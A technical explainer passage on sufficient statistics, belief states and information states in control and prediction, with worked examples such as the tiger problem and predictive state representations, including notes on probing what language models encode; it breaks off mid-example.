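# World knowledge and sufficient statistics for action: what a model's internal state encodes

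## What it means for an internal state to be sufficient

A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps everything relevant to a given question. The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the idea in 1920 for estimating unknown quantities from samples. For example, to estimate how often a bent coin lands heads from a hundred tosses, you need only the number of heads, not their order. The idea also applies to anything that predicts or acts over time, such as a thermostat, a robot or a language model. Such a system's past affects what it does next through its internal state, so we can ask which questions that state is enough to answer.

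Whether a summary of the past is sufficient depends on what it is for. A simple thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below 19 degrees and off when it rises above 21. Between those temperatures, the position of its switch records which threshold the room crossed last. The thermostat can follow its rule using only that single bit and the current reading, though neither would help someone find out whether it rained overnight. A forecaster can use a weather map, which summarizes thousands of past readings, to predict rain and wind across a whole region, but not to find out whether a particular boiler is on.

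A trained neural network could resemble the switch, the map, or a mix of the two. The question remains open for world models, which approximate how each action changes an environment's state. In *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) argues that a good internal state keeps what its task requires and drops details that would interfere, and that holding more information does not in itself make a state better.

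### Histories, hidden states and beliefs

A system's history is everything it has observed and done so far. A policy is a rule that turns the history, or a summary of it, into an action. A reward is a numerical score for each step, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

Histories are hard to work with because they grow at every step and often don't directly show what matters. A hidden state is a condition of the environment that the system cannot observe directly. In a hidden Markov model (HMM), the hidden state changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current value, and emits the symbols that an observer sees. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds actions, which influence how the hidden state changes, and rewards, which depend on the hidden state and the action. The belief state is the probability distribution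 over the hidden states given the history.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a small example. A robot is in a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the robot can tell only whether it is in the goal. When it tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes west. If a wall is in the way, it stays put. At the start, it is equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4.

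Suppose the robot moves east and does not see the goal. It could be in cell 2, having started in cell 1 and moved as intended (1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3), or in cell 4, having started there and hit the wall (also 0.3). It could also be in cell 1, if the move failed from a start in cell 1 or cell 2 (about 0.067). The remaining third is the probability that it reached the goal, which the observation rules out. Dividing the other probabilities by two thirds, so that they sum to one, gives a belief state of 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for cells 1 to 4. After a second move east without seeing the goal, the belief state is 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736.

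The general rule has the same two steps. If *b* is the old belief, *a* the action and *o* the observation, the new belief in a state *s′* is proportional to

P(*o* | *s′*, *a*) × Σₛ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*).

The sum updates the old belief to account for the action, and the factor in front weights each state by how well it fits the observation.

A robot that has these four numbers doesn't need to remember its moves because, as Kaelbling and colleagues explain, no further information about its past would improve its estimate of where it is now. Storing only the most probable cell would not be enough. The right move is east from cell 2 and west from cell 4, but a robot that had recorded only "probably cell 4" would act the same way whether the probability of cell 4 was near one half or near one. It also couldn't tell when looking for a landmark is worth the time.

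### Sufficient for which questions?

Write *h* for a history and *T*(*h*) for a summary computed from it. The summary is sufficient for a set of questions when, for every question in the set and every history, the answer given *T*(*h*) equals the answer given *h*. For sequences of tokens (the word pieces that language models process), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, take the set to be every question about the future:

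E[*f*(future) | *T*(*h*)] = E[*f*(future) | *h*], for every bounded function *f* of the tokens to come.

They call any summary that passes this test a belief state. The term is narrower in control theory, where a belief state has to be a distribution over hidden states.

As Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) note in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, the whole history trivially passes every such test. Sufficiency alone is therefore easy to achieve, and the more interesting question is how much of the history a summary can discard and still pass.

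A summary is a function of histories, and any such function sorts histories into groups that share the same value. Someone who has only the summary must therefore give the same answer for every history in a group.

Suppose two lamps, A and B, take turns to flash red or green. Each lamp repeats its own previous colour nine times in ten and otherwise switches. An observer has just seen one flash from A and then one from B. Given these two flashes, earlier ones don't change the odds of what comes next, so there are four histories to consider.

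| Last flashes (A, then B) | Chance that the next flash (A) is green | Chance that the one after (B) is green |
|---|---|---|
| red, red | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| red, green | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| green, red | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| green, green | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the only question is the colour of the next flash, two groups are enough, one for each colour that A last showed. If the questions cover the next two flashes, each of the four histories has different answers and needs its own group. A summary is minimal for a set of questions when its grouping is the coarsest that still suffices to answer them. Four groups also suffice for the next flash, but they are not minimal for it.

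Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, build a general theory of prediction on this picture. They group histories by the probabilities of the next symbol, split the groups by the next two symbols, then by the next three, and so on. The groups at the limit are the process's causal states, and two histories share a causal state exactly when futures of every length have the same probabilities after both. They prove that causal states predict as well as the whole history, and that no equally good predictor uses less memory. Each group in an equally good predictor fits inside a single causal state, apart from histories with probability zero. For the lamps, the splitting stops at four groups, which take two bits of memory, while predicting only the next flash takes one bit. Shalizi and Crutchfield state that their minimality result concerns predicting the entire future, which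 they call "the hardest job", and that a coarser grouping can be enough for a shorter task.

The one-bit summary fails one flash later, when lamp B is next and its last colour has been lost. To keep working, a summary must retain any past information needed to update it. This is one of the conditions on an information state, the control theorist's term for a summary good enough to evaluate actions.

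A gambler who is paid only for calling lamp A correctly never needs to know more than A's last colour and which lamp's turn it is. Subramanian and colleagues describe the general case, an environment whose state has two parts that evolve separately, with a reward that depends on only one of them. That part is enough for choosing the best actions, but not for predicting the next observation, which includes both parts.

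A state can also be sufficient for prediction without being sufficient for control, which Kim states as a proposition. Suppose the house announces at the start of the evening whether correct calls or wrong calls will win money. Someone who only forecasts flashes can forget the announcement, since it has no bearing on later flashes, but the gambler needs to remember it to know which calls win money. If the rules of the environment are known, an exact belief state is sufficient both for predicting observations and for working out the best action under any reward defined on the hidden state. It may also hold a lot of information that isn't needed for a particular reward.

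### The same content in different forms

Whether a summary is sufficient depends on which histories it groups together, not on how it labels the groups. A reversible recoding changes only the labels, so the recoded summary is exactly as sufficient as the original. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that any two minimal sufficient summaries for the same prediction task are reversible recodings of each other, ignoring histories of probability zero.

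A state can encode a probability without storing it as a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a hidden condition is present with probability *p* and absent otherwise. A system could store *p* itself, or it could store the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 when *p* is 0.5, about 2.2 when *p* is 0.9 and about −2.2 when *p* is 0.1. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and they are easy to update because each independent clue about a fixed condition adds to the total or subtracts from it. A researcher who searched only for *p* in a system that stored log-odds could wrongly conclude that the system had no belief about the condition.

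An internal state can be sufficient without containing any probabilities. Subramanian and colleagues discuss a machine that wears out at random and whose condition can be seen only by inspecting it. Its condition after the last inspection and any repair, together with the time since then, is enough to decide when to inspect it again. An agent can keep track of these two facts without knowing the rates of wear, which it would need to compute the belief state from them.

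Many reinforcement learning systems keep a fixed window of recent observations and actions. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) uses such a window as a simple example of a state that is easy to maintain but does not, in general, meet the conditions for an information state. An observation that is no longer in the window may still matter.

Form does matter a great deal when a researcher tries to read the state. Researchers typically use a probe, a small function fitted to recover some quantity from a network's activations (the numbers that its units take on for a given input). A linear probe, which can only add up activations with fixed weights, recovers the log-odds perfectly from a network that stores log-odds, but it can only approximate the probability *p*. A more flexible probe recovers both, but it may itself perform the computation that the researcher wants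 to attribute to the network.

### Three questions to ask of any system

It is easy to run together what a system needs, what it has and what it uses. Three questions keep them apart:

1. Which distinctions between histories does the training objective require?
2. Which distinctions does the system keep?
3. Which distinctions does its behaviour depend on?

The objective determines mathematically which information a model must keep, and in a small enough environment a researcher can work this out before any network exists. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026), a study of models that learn first to predict and then to earn a reward, does this for a set of artificial worlds. To predict, a model must keep every distinction among pasts that changes what comes next, but it may not need all of those distinctions to earn the reward. Researchers have to measure what a trained model keeps, usually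 with probes. To learn what its behaviour depends on, they have to change the internal state and see whether the output changes too.

A network may keep less information in one place than the whole task requires. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can look back at earlier tokens at each step. As Teoh and colleagues point out, training on the next token therefore does not guarantee that the network's final-layer state at each step is a sufficient summary of the past. The information may instead be spread over many positions.

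A network may also keep far more information than it needs. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, re-examine an experiment in which a network learned to estimate a quantity from two noisy cues. The experimenters froze the network and attached its hidden layer to a larger network that received a third cue, and the larger network then combined all three optimally. This result doesn't show that the hidden layer encoded a belief about the quantity, because the raw inputs are trivially sufficient, so a "copycat" layer that merely passes them along would do equally well. Kalburge and Lengyel call inferring a belief from such a result the readout fallacy. To avoid it, they train one probe to recover the correct belief and another to recover the raw inputs. When they did this for several simple networks that earlier work had credited with probabilistic representations,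 they found that the networks had reformatted their inputs without compressing them into a belief.

Minimality is a strict standard. A network that encodes both the right belief and a copy of its evidence fails it, even though it has at least as much information as one that encodes only the belief and may be better prepared for a new task. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for this with a weaker category, in which the belief is easy to read from part of the network's activity and the extra information remains alongside it. Their objection to relying on decodability alone still applies, because a probe that recovers a belief from a layer may have computed it from a record of the inputs instead of finding it there.

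This matters to anyone who hopes to read facts out of a model, especially latent knowledge, which is loosely the information that a model has but its outputs do not report. A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to work out a fact, but not whether the model itself ever works it out or acts on it. A failed probe is even harder to interpret. The model may never have needed the fact, in which case its activations may not contain the information for any probe to find, or it may hold the fact in a form that this probe cannot read.

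Asking a model what it believes is a different measurement from probing its activations. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses both methods to estimate what agents moving around a grid believe about their position, a key and a door. It analyses the two estimates separately and computes the gap between belief and action from the probes alone, because the model answers questions in separate runs from the ones in which it acts.

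## Control with a known model: the tiger problem and a risk-averse variant

A designer who knows every probability and reward in an environment can work out exactly which distinctions a controller has to keep. Control theorists did this in the 1960s and found that the belief state is enough to choose the best actions when the aim is to maximize expected total reward. Some other aims require more than the belief state, even in the same environment with the same observations.

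### Why a belief is enough when costs add up

The rule that updated the corridor robot's belief from *b* to *b′* is called the Bayes filter. Its last step divides by P(*o* | *b*, *a*), which is also the probability, given belief *b*, that the agent will observe *o* after taking action *a*. An agent that has the belief can therefore list every observation that might follow an action, with its probability and the new belief it would lead to.

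In 1965 the control theorist Karl Johan Åström used this fact to remove the hidden state from the planning problem. Bowyer (2021), in *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)*, sets out the argument, which works backwards from the last decision. It minimises a cost, which is the same as maximising a reward with the sign changed. At the last decision, the expected cost of an action is its cost *g*(*s*, *a*) in each hidden state, averaged using the belief. At any earlier decision *k*, the agent adds the cost it expects to face afterwards:

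*Vₖ*(*b*) = minₐ [ Σₛ *b*(*s*) *g*(*s*, *a*) + Σₒ P(*o* | *b*, *a*) *Vₖ₊₁*(*b′*) ].

The history affects the right-hand side only through *b*, so two histories with the same belief have the same best action and the same expected future cost. Åström concluded that controlling a system with a hidden state is equivalent to controlling a fully visible system whose state is the belief.

Others reached similar results at about the same time. Charlotte Striebel defined sufficient statistics for control in 1965, and Subramanian and colleagues relate their definition of an information state to hers. In *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Hidden Markov Models*, Fernandez-Gaucherand and Marcus (1996) credit the original proof to the mathematician Albert Shiryaev, in the early 1960s.

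All of this assumes that the total cost is the sum of the costs at each step. When the agent chooses its next action, its past cost is already fixed. The agent may not know how large that cost was, but its expected value adds the same amount to every option, so it can't change which option is best.

### Two conditions for an information state

The belief is one summary that works, but there may be smaller ones. Subramanian and colleagues give a general test that doesn't mention hidden states at all. A summary *T*(*h*) of the history *h* is an information state if it meets two conditions for every history and every action *a*:

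1. It is sufficient to evaluate performance: E[reward | *h*, *a*] = E[reward | *T*(*h*), *a*].
2. It is sufficient to predict itself: the next value of *T* has the same probabilities given *T*(*h*) and *a* as it has given *h* and *a*.

They prove that an agent planning with any such summary can do as well as one that remembers everything. Like Åström's, the proof works backwards in time. If the best achievable reward from the next step onwards depends only on the next value of *T*, the second condition lets the agent forecast that reward from the present value. The first condition lets it forecast the immediate reward from the present value too, so the best achievable reward from the present step also depends only on *T*.

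The second condition can be hard to check, so Subramanian and colleagues offer two stricter conditions that together imply it. The agent must be able to compute the next value of the summary from the present value, the action and the new observation. The present value must also give the right probabilities for the next observation. The belief meets both conditions. But a summary can be an information state even if it can't be used to predict observations, as with the gambler who ignores lamp B. Predictive states, by contrast, consist entirely of predictions. Sinha and Mahajan include the first of these stricter conditions in their definition of an agent's state, whether or not that state is good enough for optimal control.

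Some information states are much smaller than the belief. In a linear system with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, a standard model in engineering, the agent needs only the mean of the belief. In a fully visible system whose movements and rewards are symmetric about zero, the agent needs only its distance from zero.

Subramanian and colleagues point to a stricter 2012 definition by Adlakha and colleagues, which also requires an information state to predict the hidden state as well as the full history does. Such an information state contains the belief by definition, whereas whether one that meets only the two conditions does so depends on the problem.

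### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate planning with beliefs using an agent that faces two closed doors. Behind one is a tiger and behind the other a reward. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point, and it then hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time and on the wrong side otherwise. Once it opens a door, the game starts again with the tiger behind a random door.

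Let *p* be the probability that the tiger is on the left, and suppose the agent has one decision left. Opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 110*p* − 100. Listening has a reward of −1, so opening the right-hand door is better only when *p* is above 0.9. By symmetry, opening the left-hand door is better only when *p* is below 0.1.

Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the Bayes filter is simple here. Each "left" multiplies the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each "right" divides them by the same number. Starting from even odds, the results are:

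| "Lefts" minus "rights" | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door | Best action with one decision left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 | listen |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | listen |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | open right |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 | open right |

An agent that stored only the entry in the last column would store "listen" at a belief of 0.5 and also at 0.85. If it then heard another "left", the first belief would rise to 0.85, where listening is still best, and the second would rise to 0.97, where it should open the right-hand door. The stored word and the new sound are the same in both cases, so the agent couldn't tell which case it was in. The best action is a function of the belief, but updating the stored action requires more information than the action itself. A recurrent network, which carries its memory forward from step to step, faces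 the same constraint when it learns from rewards.

The gap between acting and updating is even wider with two decisions left. Listening first is then at least as good as opening a door at every belief, because opening a door would restart the game and the agent would have to use its last decision to listen. The agent therefore needs no memory to choose its first action. Yet Kaelbling and colleagues find five different plans, each best over its own range of beliefs, with boundaries at 0.02, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.98. An agent at 0.5 should listen and then listen again whatever it hears. At 0.85, it should listen and then open the right-hand door if it hears "left", but listen again if it hears "right". Above 0.98, it should listen and then open the right-hand door whatever it hears.

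When the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, the agent needs at least three decisions for the expected gain from listening to exceed its penalty. The agent listens twice, and 74.5% of the time it hears the tiger on the same side both times and opens the other door. Otherwise it listens once more. Its expected total is 2.72. Without any information, the best it could do is listen three times, for a total of −3, while an agent that always saw the tiger would collect 30. Åström proved that the value of acting on a belief always lies between the values with no information and with full information.

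The agent doesn't need to store a probability to do any of this. After *L* "lefts" and *R* "rights" from an even start, the odds are

(0.85^*L* × 0.15^*R*) ÷ (0.15^*L* × 0.85^*R*) = (0.85/0.15)^(*L* − *R*).

Only the difference between the number of "lefts" and "rights" matters, so one "left" produces the same belief as five "lefts" and four "rights". The difference and the belief correspond one-to-one, so each can be computed from the other. The agent can track the difference by adding or subtracting one after each observation, and reset it to zero after opening a door.

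The agent can keep the count without knowing how reliable its hearing is, but it needs to know this to turn the count into a probability. A count of 2 means a belief of 0.97 if listening is right 85% of the time, and 0.78 if it is right 65% of the time. Someone who found the number 2 in the agent's memory would need to know the environment to say what the agent "believes".

When the game goes on indefinitely and later rewards count for slightly less, the best rule is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, then open the door on the other side. From an even start, this requires a counter with five values, from −2 to 2. Kaelbling and colleagues find that if listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent should wait for a lead of five, which requires eleven values. They also note that some problems with only two hidden states have no best controller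 with finite memory.

A state can be enough to carry out one policy without being enough to evaluate every alternative. A five-value counter, for example, can run the best rule perfectly. But if the agent kept listening after reaching a lead of two, the counter could not record a lead of three, and the agent could no longer track its belief correctly.

### When past costs stop cancelling out

A standard way to model a risk-averse agent is to have it minimise E[exp(total cost)] instead of the average total cost. The exponential penalises large totals disproportionately. Multiplying the total by a small positive number before taking the exponential makes the agent only slightly risk-averse, so that it minimises roughly the average cost plus a small penalty for variance.

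In a simple example, a hidden condition *s* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent makes one final choice without further observations. Action A gives a loss of 0 if *s* = 0 and 1 if *s* = 1. Action B gives a loss of 1.2 if *s* = 0 and 0.2 if *s* = 1. We compare two cases. In the first, the agent has no past loss. In the second, its past loss is 1 if *s* = 1 and 0 if *s* = 0, but it has not observed that loss.

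| Action | Cost if *s* = 0 | Cost if *s* = 1 | E[exp(total)], no past cost | E[exp(total)], past cost of 1 if *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1.86 | 4.19 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.27 | 3.32 |

With no past cost, A is better because (1 + e)/2 is less than (e^1.2 + e^0.2)/2. With the unseen past cost, B is better because it acts as a hedge. Its total cost is 1.2 in both conditions, while A's is either 0 or 2. The agent's belief is 50–50 with or without the past cost, so any rule that chooses using the belief alone must be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

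An agent that minimised the average cost would choose A in both cases. The past cost raises the average by 0.5 for each action, to 1.0 for A and 1.2 for B, so the difference between them is unchanged.

A known past cost would not change the risk-averse choice either. For example, a known cost of 1 multiplies both expected values by e, which leaves their order the same. The past cost can change the choice only when it is uncertain and depends on the hidden condition.

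According to Fernandez-Gaucherand and Marcus, Shiryaev had proved by 1964 that the belief is not in general sufficient for non-additive costs. In particular, it is not sufficient for the exponential criterion. They note that a 1977 paper on risk-sensitive decisions overlooked this result, so its claims to have found optimal policies were invalid.

One remedy is to treat the accumulated cost as part of the hidden state and keep a joint belief about the condition and the cost. In the second case above, the agent would give equal probability to *s* = 0 with an accumulated cost of 0 and *s* = 1 with an accumulated cost of 1. This joint belief is enough for any objective that depends on the total cost, but it can be large because it has an entry for every combination of condition and past cost. The exponential criterion allows a much smaller summary.

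### A belief weighted by cost

James, Baras and Elliott (1994), in *Risk-Sensitive Control and Dynamic Games for Partially Observed Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, found an information state for the exponential criterion. It has one weight for each hidden state, which is, up to a factor common to all states,

*w*(*s*) = *b*(*s*) × E[exp(past cost) | *s*, *h*].

The first part is the ordinary belief. The second is large for hidden states in which the agent has probably already incurred a high cost. In the example without a past cost, both weights are 0.5. With the unseen cost, they are 0.5 and 0.5e (about 1.36). To evaluate an action, the agent multiplies each weight by the exponential of the action's cost in that state and adds the results. For action B with the unseen cost, this gives 0.5 × 3.32 + 1.36 × 1.22 = 3.32, as in the table.

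The weights can also update themselves. In the version for a finite number of hidden states that Fernandez-Gaucherand and Marcus use, with *c*(*s*, *a*) as the cost of one step, the new weight is proportional to

P(*o* | *s′*, *a*) × Σₛ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) exp(*c*(*s*, *a*)) *w*(*s*).

This is the Bayes filter with one extra factor, the exponential of the latest cost. As risk aversion shrinks to zero, that factor goes to 1, leaving the ordinary filter. James and colleagues prove that an optimal policy can depend on this state alone, so they call it a sufficient statistic for the risk-sensitive problem.

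Fernandez-Gaucherand and Marcus also prove that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes the best action, so the weights can be rescaled to sum to one. In the example, the rescaled weights are 0.5 and 0.5 without the past cost, and 0.27 and 0.73 with it. Action B becomes the better choice once the rescaled weight on *s* = 1 exceeds 0.61. The agent therefore acts as though it were 73% sure that *s* = 1, although the evidence supports only 50%.

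*Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Quantum Systems* (James, 2003) extends the idea to quantum systems and describes the resulting state as knowledge of the system "tempered by our purpose". James notes that this state no longer gives the best estimates of the system's properties. For an ordinary additive cost, an engineer can design the estimator without knowing the cost and then design a controller that acts on the estimates. The risk-sensitive solution still has an estimator and a controller, but the estimator's equations include the cost.

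Fernandez-Gaucherand and Marcus apply the theory to a machine that may have failed without anyone noticing. Running a failed machine costs *C* per period, replacing it costs a larger amount *R*, and a sensor reports its condition with some errors. Each period of running a machine that might have failed multiplies the weight on failure by an extra exp(*C*), even if the sensor gives no useful information. The unseen past cost in the earlier example could arise this way in practice. If replacement is ever worthwhile at a given stage, it is best when the weight on failure is large enough relative to the weight on working.

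A risk-averse owner will sometimes pay less to replace the machine than a risk-neutral owner would, because replacement is itself a gamble. The old machine may be fine, and the new one may fail. In the limit of infinite risk aversion, the owner never replaces the machine if *R* is at least 2*C*, and otherwise replaces it in every period except the last. The information state still records the sensor's evidence, but the optimal behaviour no longer depends on it.

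An agent that considers only the worst case may not need probabilities. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2023) describes two information states that earlier work used for such problems. One is the set of hidden states consistent with the history. The other, used when costs add up over time, records the largest cost the agent could have accumulated so far. James and colleagues connect their risk-sensitive approach to this one. As the noise in their system shrinks to zero, the risk-sensitive problem becomes a game against an adversary that chooses the disturbances, and the suitably scaled logarithm of the weights becomes an information state for that game.

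### Can we recover the belief?

The cost-weighted state contains the belief as a factor, but someone who reads the state can't necessarily separate that factor out. In the example with the unseen cost, the weights were 0.5 and 1.36. A different history could have led to a belief of 0.27 and 0.73 and a known past cost of 0.62 that was the same under either hidden condition. Since exp(0.62) is about 1.86, the weights would again be 0.5 and 1.36. Agents with these two histories have the same information state and the same best action, but one is undecided about *s* and the other is fairly confident that it is 1.

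The two agents would also make different forecasts. If a sensor that is right 85% of the time were about to report on *s*, the first agent should expect the report "1" with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.66. The weights are sufficient for choosing actions under this objective, but not for predicting observations, because the weights alone can't provide both probabilities.

This doesn't conflict with the requirement that an information state predict its own next value, which depends on the next observation, because James and colleagues plan under an artificial probability distribution. In that distribution, observations are pure noise, unrelated to the hidden state, and the weights carry the information about how likely each observation really was. The expected cost is the same, so the planner doesn't need to predict observations under their real probabilities. The two conditions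 of Subramanian and colleagues don't directly cover this construction because they use real probabilities and a reward at each step.

The belief can be recovered from the weights when the past cost doesn't depend on the hidden state, as in James's example where the cost depends only on the agent's control actions. The weights are then the belief multiplied by a known number, so rescaling them to sum to one gives the belief. This also works whenever the agent observes each cost as it occurs, provided that it also uses each cost as evidence about the hidden state.

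A risk-averse agent in the tiger problem can also recover its belief. Listening costs 1 wherever the tiger is. The cost of opening a door depends on the tiger's position, but opening it also puts the tiger behind a random door, so the past cost is independent of the new position. The weights are therefore always proportional to the belief, and the count of "lefts" minus "rights" is still enough.

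Risk aversion only makes the agent need more evidence before it opens a door. Suppose it has one decision left and multiplies every cost by 0.01 before taking the exponential. The belief at which it should open the right-hand door rises from 0.90 to 0.94, and a lead of two "lefts" is still enough. With a multiplier of 0.05, the threshold is 0.997, and the agent needs a lead of four. In this problem, the change of objective only moves a threshold on the same internal state, though in other cases it can require a different state.

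In an intermediate case, the hidden condition never changes and the agent remembers its actions. The agent can then calculate the total loss it would have incurred so far under each condition, divide each weight by the matching exponential, and rescale the results to get the belief. It could not recover the belief from the weights alone.

### Approximate information states

A state that an agent learns from data will rarely meet the two conditions exactly, so it matters how much the agent loses when the state meets them only approximately. Subramanian and colleagues call a summary an approximate information state if, for every history and action, it can be used to estimate the reward to within ε and to predict its own next value with a distribution within δ of the true one.

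They then compare the best policy that uses the whole history with the policy that an agent gets by planning with the approximate state as if it were exact. Over *T* steps, the expected total reward of the second policy falls short by at most

2 × [*T*ε + (ρ₂ + … + ρ_*T*) δ].

Here ρ_*t* measures how strongly the estimated future reward at step *t* depends on the state. If the distance between two distributions is measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, ρ_*t* is half the gap between the highest and lowest estimated future rewards.

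Suppose there are ten steps, the reward estimates are within 0.1, the forecasts are within 0.01 and the gap is 20 at every step. The loss is then at most 2 × (1 + 0.9), or 3.8. The same forecasting error can cause a larger loss when the gap is larger or the task lasts longer. Dave and colleagues prove a similar result for worst-case objectives, which limits the worst-case loss instead of the average loss.

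An agent can try to reduce the two errors by training, without knowing the hidden states or the rules of the environment. Subramanian and colleagues use this in a learning method that minimises a weighted combination of the squared errors. But a low average error on the training data doesn't establish the values of ε and δ in the formula, because those have to hold for every history, including ones the agent has never seen.

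The bound can also greatly overstate the loss. A tiger counter that stops at 2 treats every larger lead as the same. For leads of two or more, the true reward for opening the right-hand door ranges from 6.7 to almost 10, so any single estimate is sometimes off by about 1.7. The forecasts are also off, because if the agent listens once more, a lead of exactly two drops to one 17% of the time, while a larger lead never does. Both errors count toward the bound, yet the counter can follow the best long-run rule from an even start without any loss, because that rule never listens again once the lead reaches two. Yang (2023), in *Discrete Approximate Information States in Partially Observable Environments*, writes that for learned states, it is unclear whether the bounds are tight or lead to good performance in practice.

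Even a tight bound on the lost reward would not show that the state contains a belief. An information state can be exact, with both errors at zero, and still leave out everything about the hidden state that the reward doesn't depend on.

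## States built only from predictions

A belief state assigns probabilities to conditions that nobody observes. A designer with a complete model can list those conditions, but an agent that learns from experience starts without a list. In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed a kind of state that doesn't need one. It consists entirely of probabilities of what the agent would observe if it took particular actions.

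### Tests and core tests

A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "listen, hear left, listen, hear left" in the tiger problem. The test's prediction is the probability that the agent would get those observations, in that order, if it took those actions. The agent doesn't have to carry out the test.

A list of predictions is a predictive state representation (PSR) if it determines the prediction for every other test. Littman and colleagues mostly study linear PSRs, in which the prediction for each test is a weighted sum of the listed predictions, and the weights for that test are the same after every history. The tests on a shortest such list are called core tests.

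The simplest examples have no actions. Suppose a process has two hidden states. State A emits a 1 with probability 0.9 and state B with probability 0.2, and otherwise they emit a 0. After each symbol, the process stays in its state with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves to the other one. If *b* is the belief that the process is now in A, the chance that the next symbol is a 1 is

0.9*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*) = 0.2 + 0.7*b*.

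Anyone who knows the chance that the next observation is a 1 can work out *b*, the belief in A, so this single prediction contains the same information as the belief. When *b* = 0.5, the chance of a 1 is 0.55. Seeing a 1 raises *b* to 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. The process may then move, which lowers *b* to 0.69, so the chance of another 1 is 0.68.

An agent can reach the same number without using *b*. Let *q* be the chance that the next symbol is a 1. The chance that the next two symbols are both 1 is 0.88*q* − 0.108. Dividing by *q* gives the chance of a second 1 once the first has appeared, so the agent can update *q* as follows:

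- after a 1, the new *q* is 0.88 − 0.108/*q*
- after a 0, the new *q* is 0.34 + 0.06(*q* − 0.2)/(1 − *q*).

From 0.55, these give 0.68 and 0.39. Neither formula mentions A or B.

The general update works the same way. Suppose the agent takes action *a* and sees *o*. For each core test *t*, the new prediction is

P(*t* | *h*, *a*, *o*) = P(*a*, *o*, then *t* | *h*) ÷ P(*a*, *o* | *h*).

The numerator and denominator are both predictions for tests, so the agent can compute them from its current state. It can therefore always update a predictive state without the earlier history, as the definition of an information state requires.

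### The matrix of histories and tests

Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, derive all this from one infinite table. It has a row for every history and a column for every test, and each entry is the prediction for that test after that history. Here is a corner of the table for the two-state process, starting from *b* = 0.5:

| History | Test: 1 | Test: 0 | Test: 1 then 1 |
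|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.376 |
| 1 | 0.684 | 0.316 | 0.494 |
| 0 | 0.387 | 0.613 | 0.232 |
| 1 then 1 | 0.722 | 0.278 | 0.527 |

In every row, the last entry is 0.772 times the first minus 0.108 times the second. Every further column is also a weighted sum of the first two, so the tests "1" and "0" are core tests. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns such that none is a weighted sum of the others, which is two here. The predictions for "1" and "0" add up to one, so the agent needs to store only one of them.

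The rank of the table is at most *k*, the number of hidden states. If the agent knew which hidden state the process was in, it would have a definite prediction for every test, so each hidden state gives one full row of predictions. After a real history, the agent is unsure of the state, and its prediction for each test is an average over these *k* rows, weighted by its belief in each state. The table's infinitely many rows are therefore all mixtures of the same *k* rows.

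The rank can be lower than *k*, and some systems of low rank can't be reproduced by any HMM with finitely many states. Singh and colleagues cite one of rank three, constructed by Herbert Jaeger. They trace the difference to the weights, which can be negative in a PSR, like the −0.108 above, while the numbers that update a belief state are probabilities and can't be negative. For this reason, they treat the table as the system itself, and a POMDP as one way to generate it.

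Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built a similar table for language models. They took up to 10,000 pieces of text as histories and up to 10,000 others as futures, joined each history to each future, and recorded the model's probabilities for various next tokens in logarithmic form. For every model they tried, a matrix of much lower rank closely approximated the full table. An untrained model did not have this structure, which appeared early in training. The low rank doesn't give a number of hidden states, because the argument about mixtures of rows applies only to the probabilities themselves, and these entries are based on their logarithms.

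### Comparison with POMDPs and fixed windows

Littman and colleagues compare their proposal with two older ones. A *k*-order Markov model uses the last *k* actions and observations as its state. It is easy to learn, because the learner can count what followed each sequence of that length, but the state excludes everything older. A POMDP's belief state can preserve the effect of an event from any time in the past, but it depends on a good model of the hidden states, and methods for learning such a model from data often get stuck in poor solutions.

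Their example is a line of five positions. The action "float" moves the system one position left or right at random, or leaves it in place if it would go past an end. The action "reset" sends it to the far right. The agent sees a 1 only if it resets when the system is already there, and a 0 in every other case. After a reset, the chance that another reset would show a 1 depends on how many times the system has floated since:

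| Floats since the last reset | Chance that a reset shows a 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.375 |
| 5 or 6 | 0.3125 |

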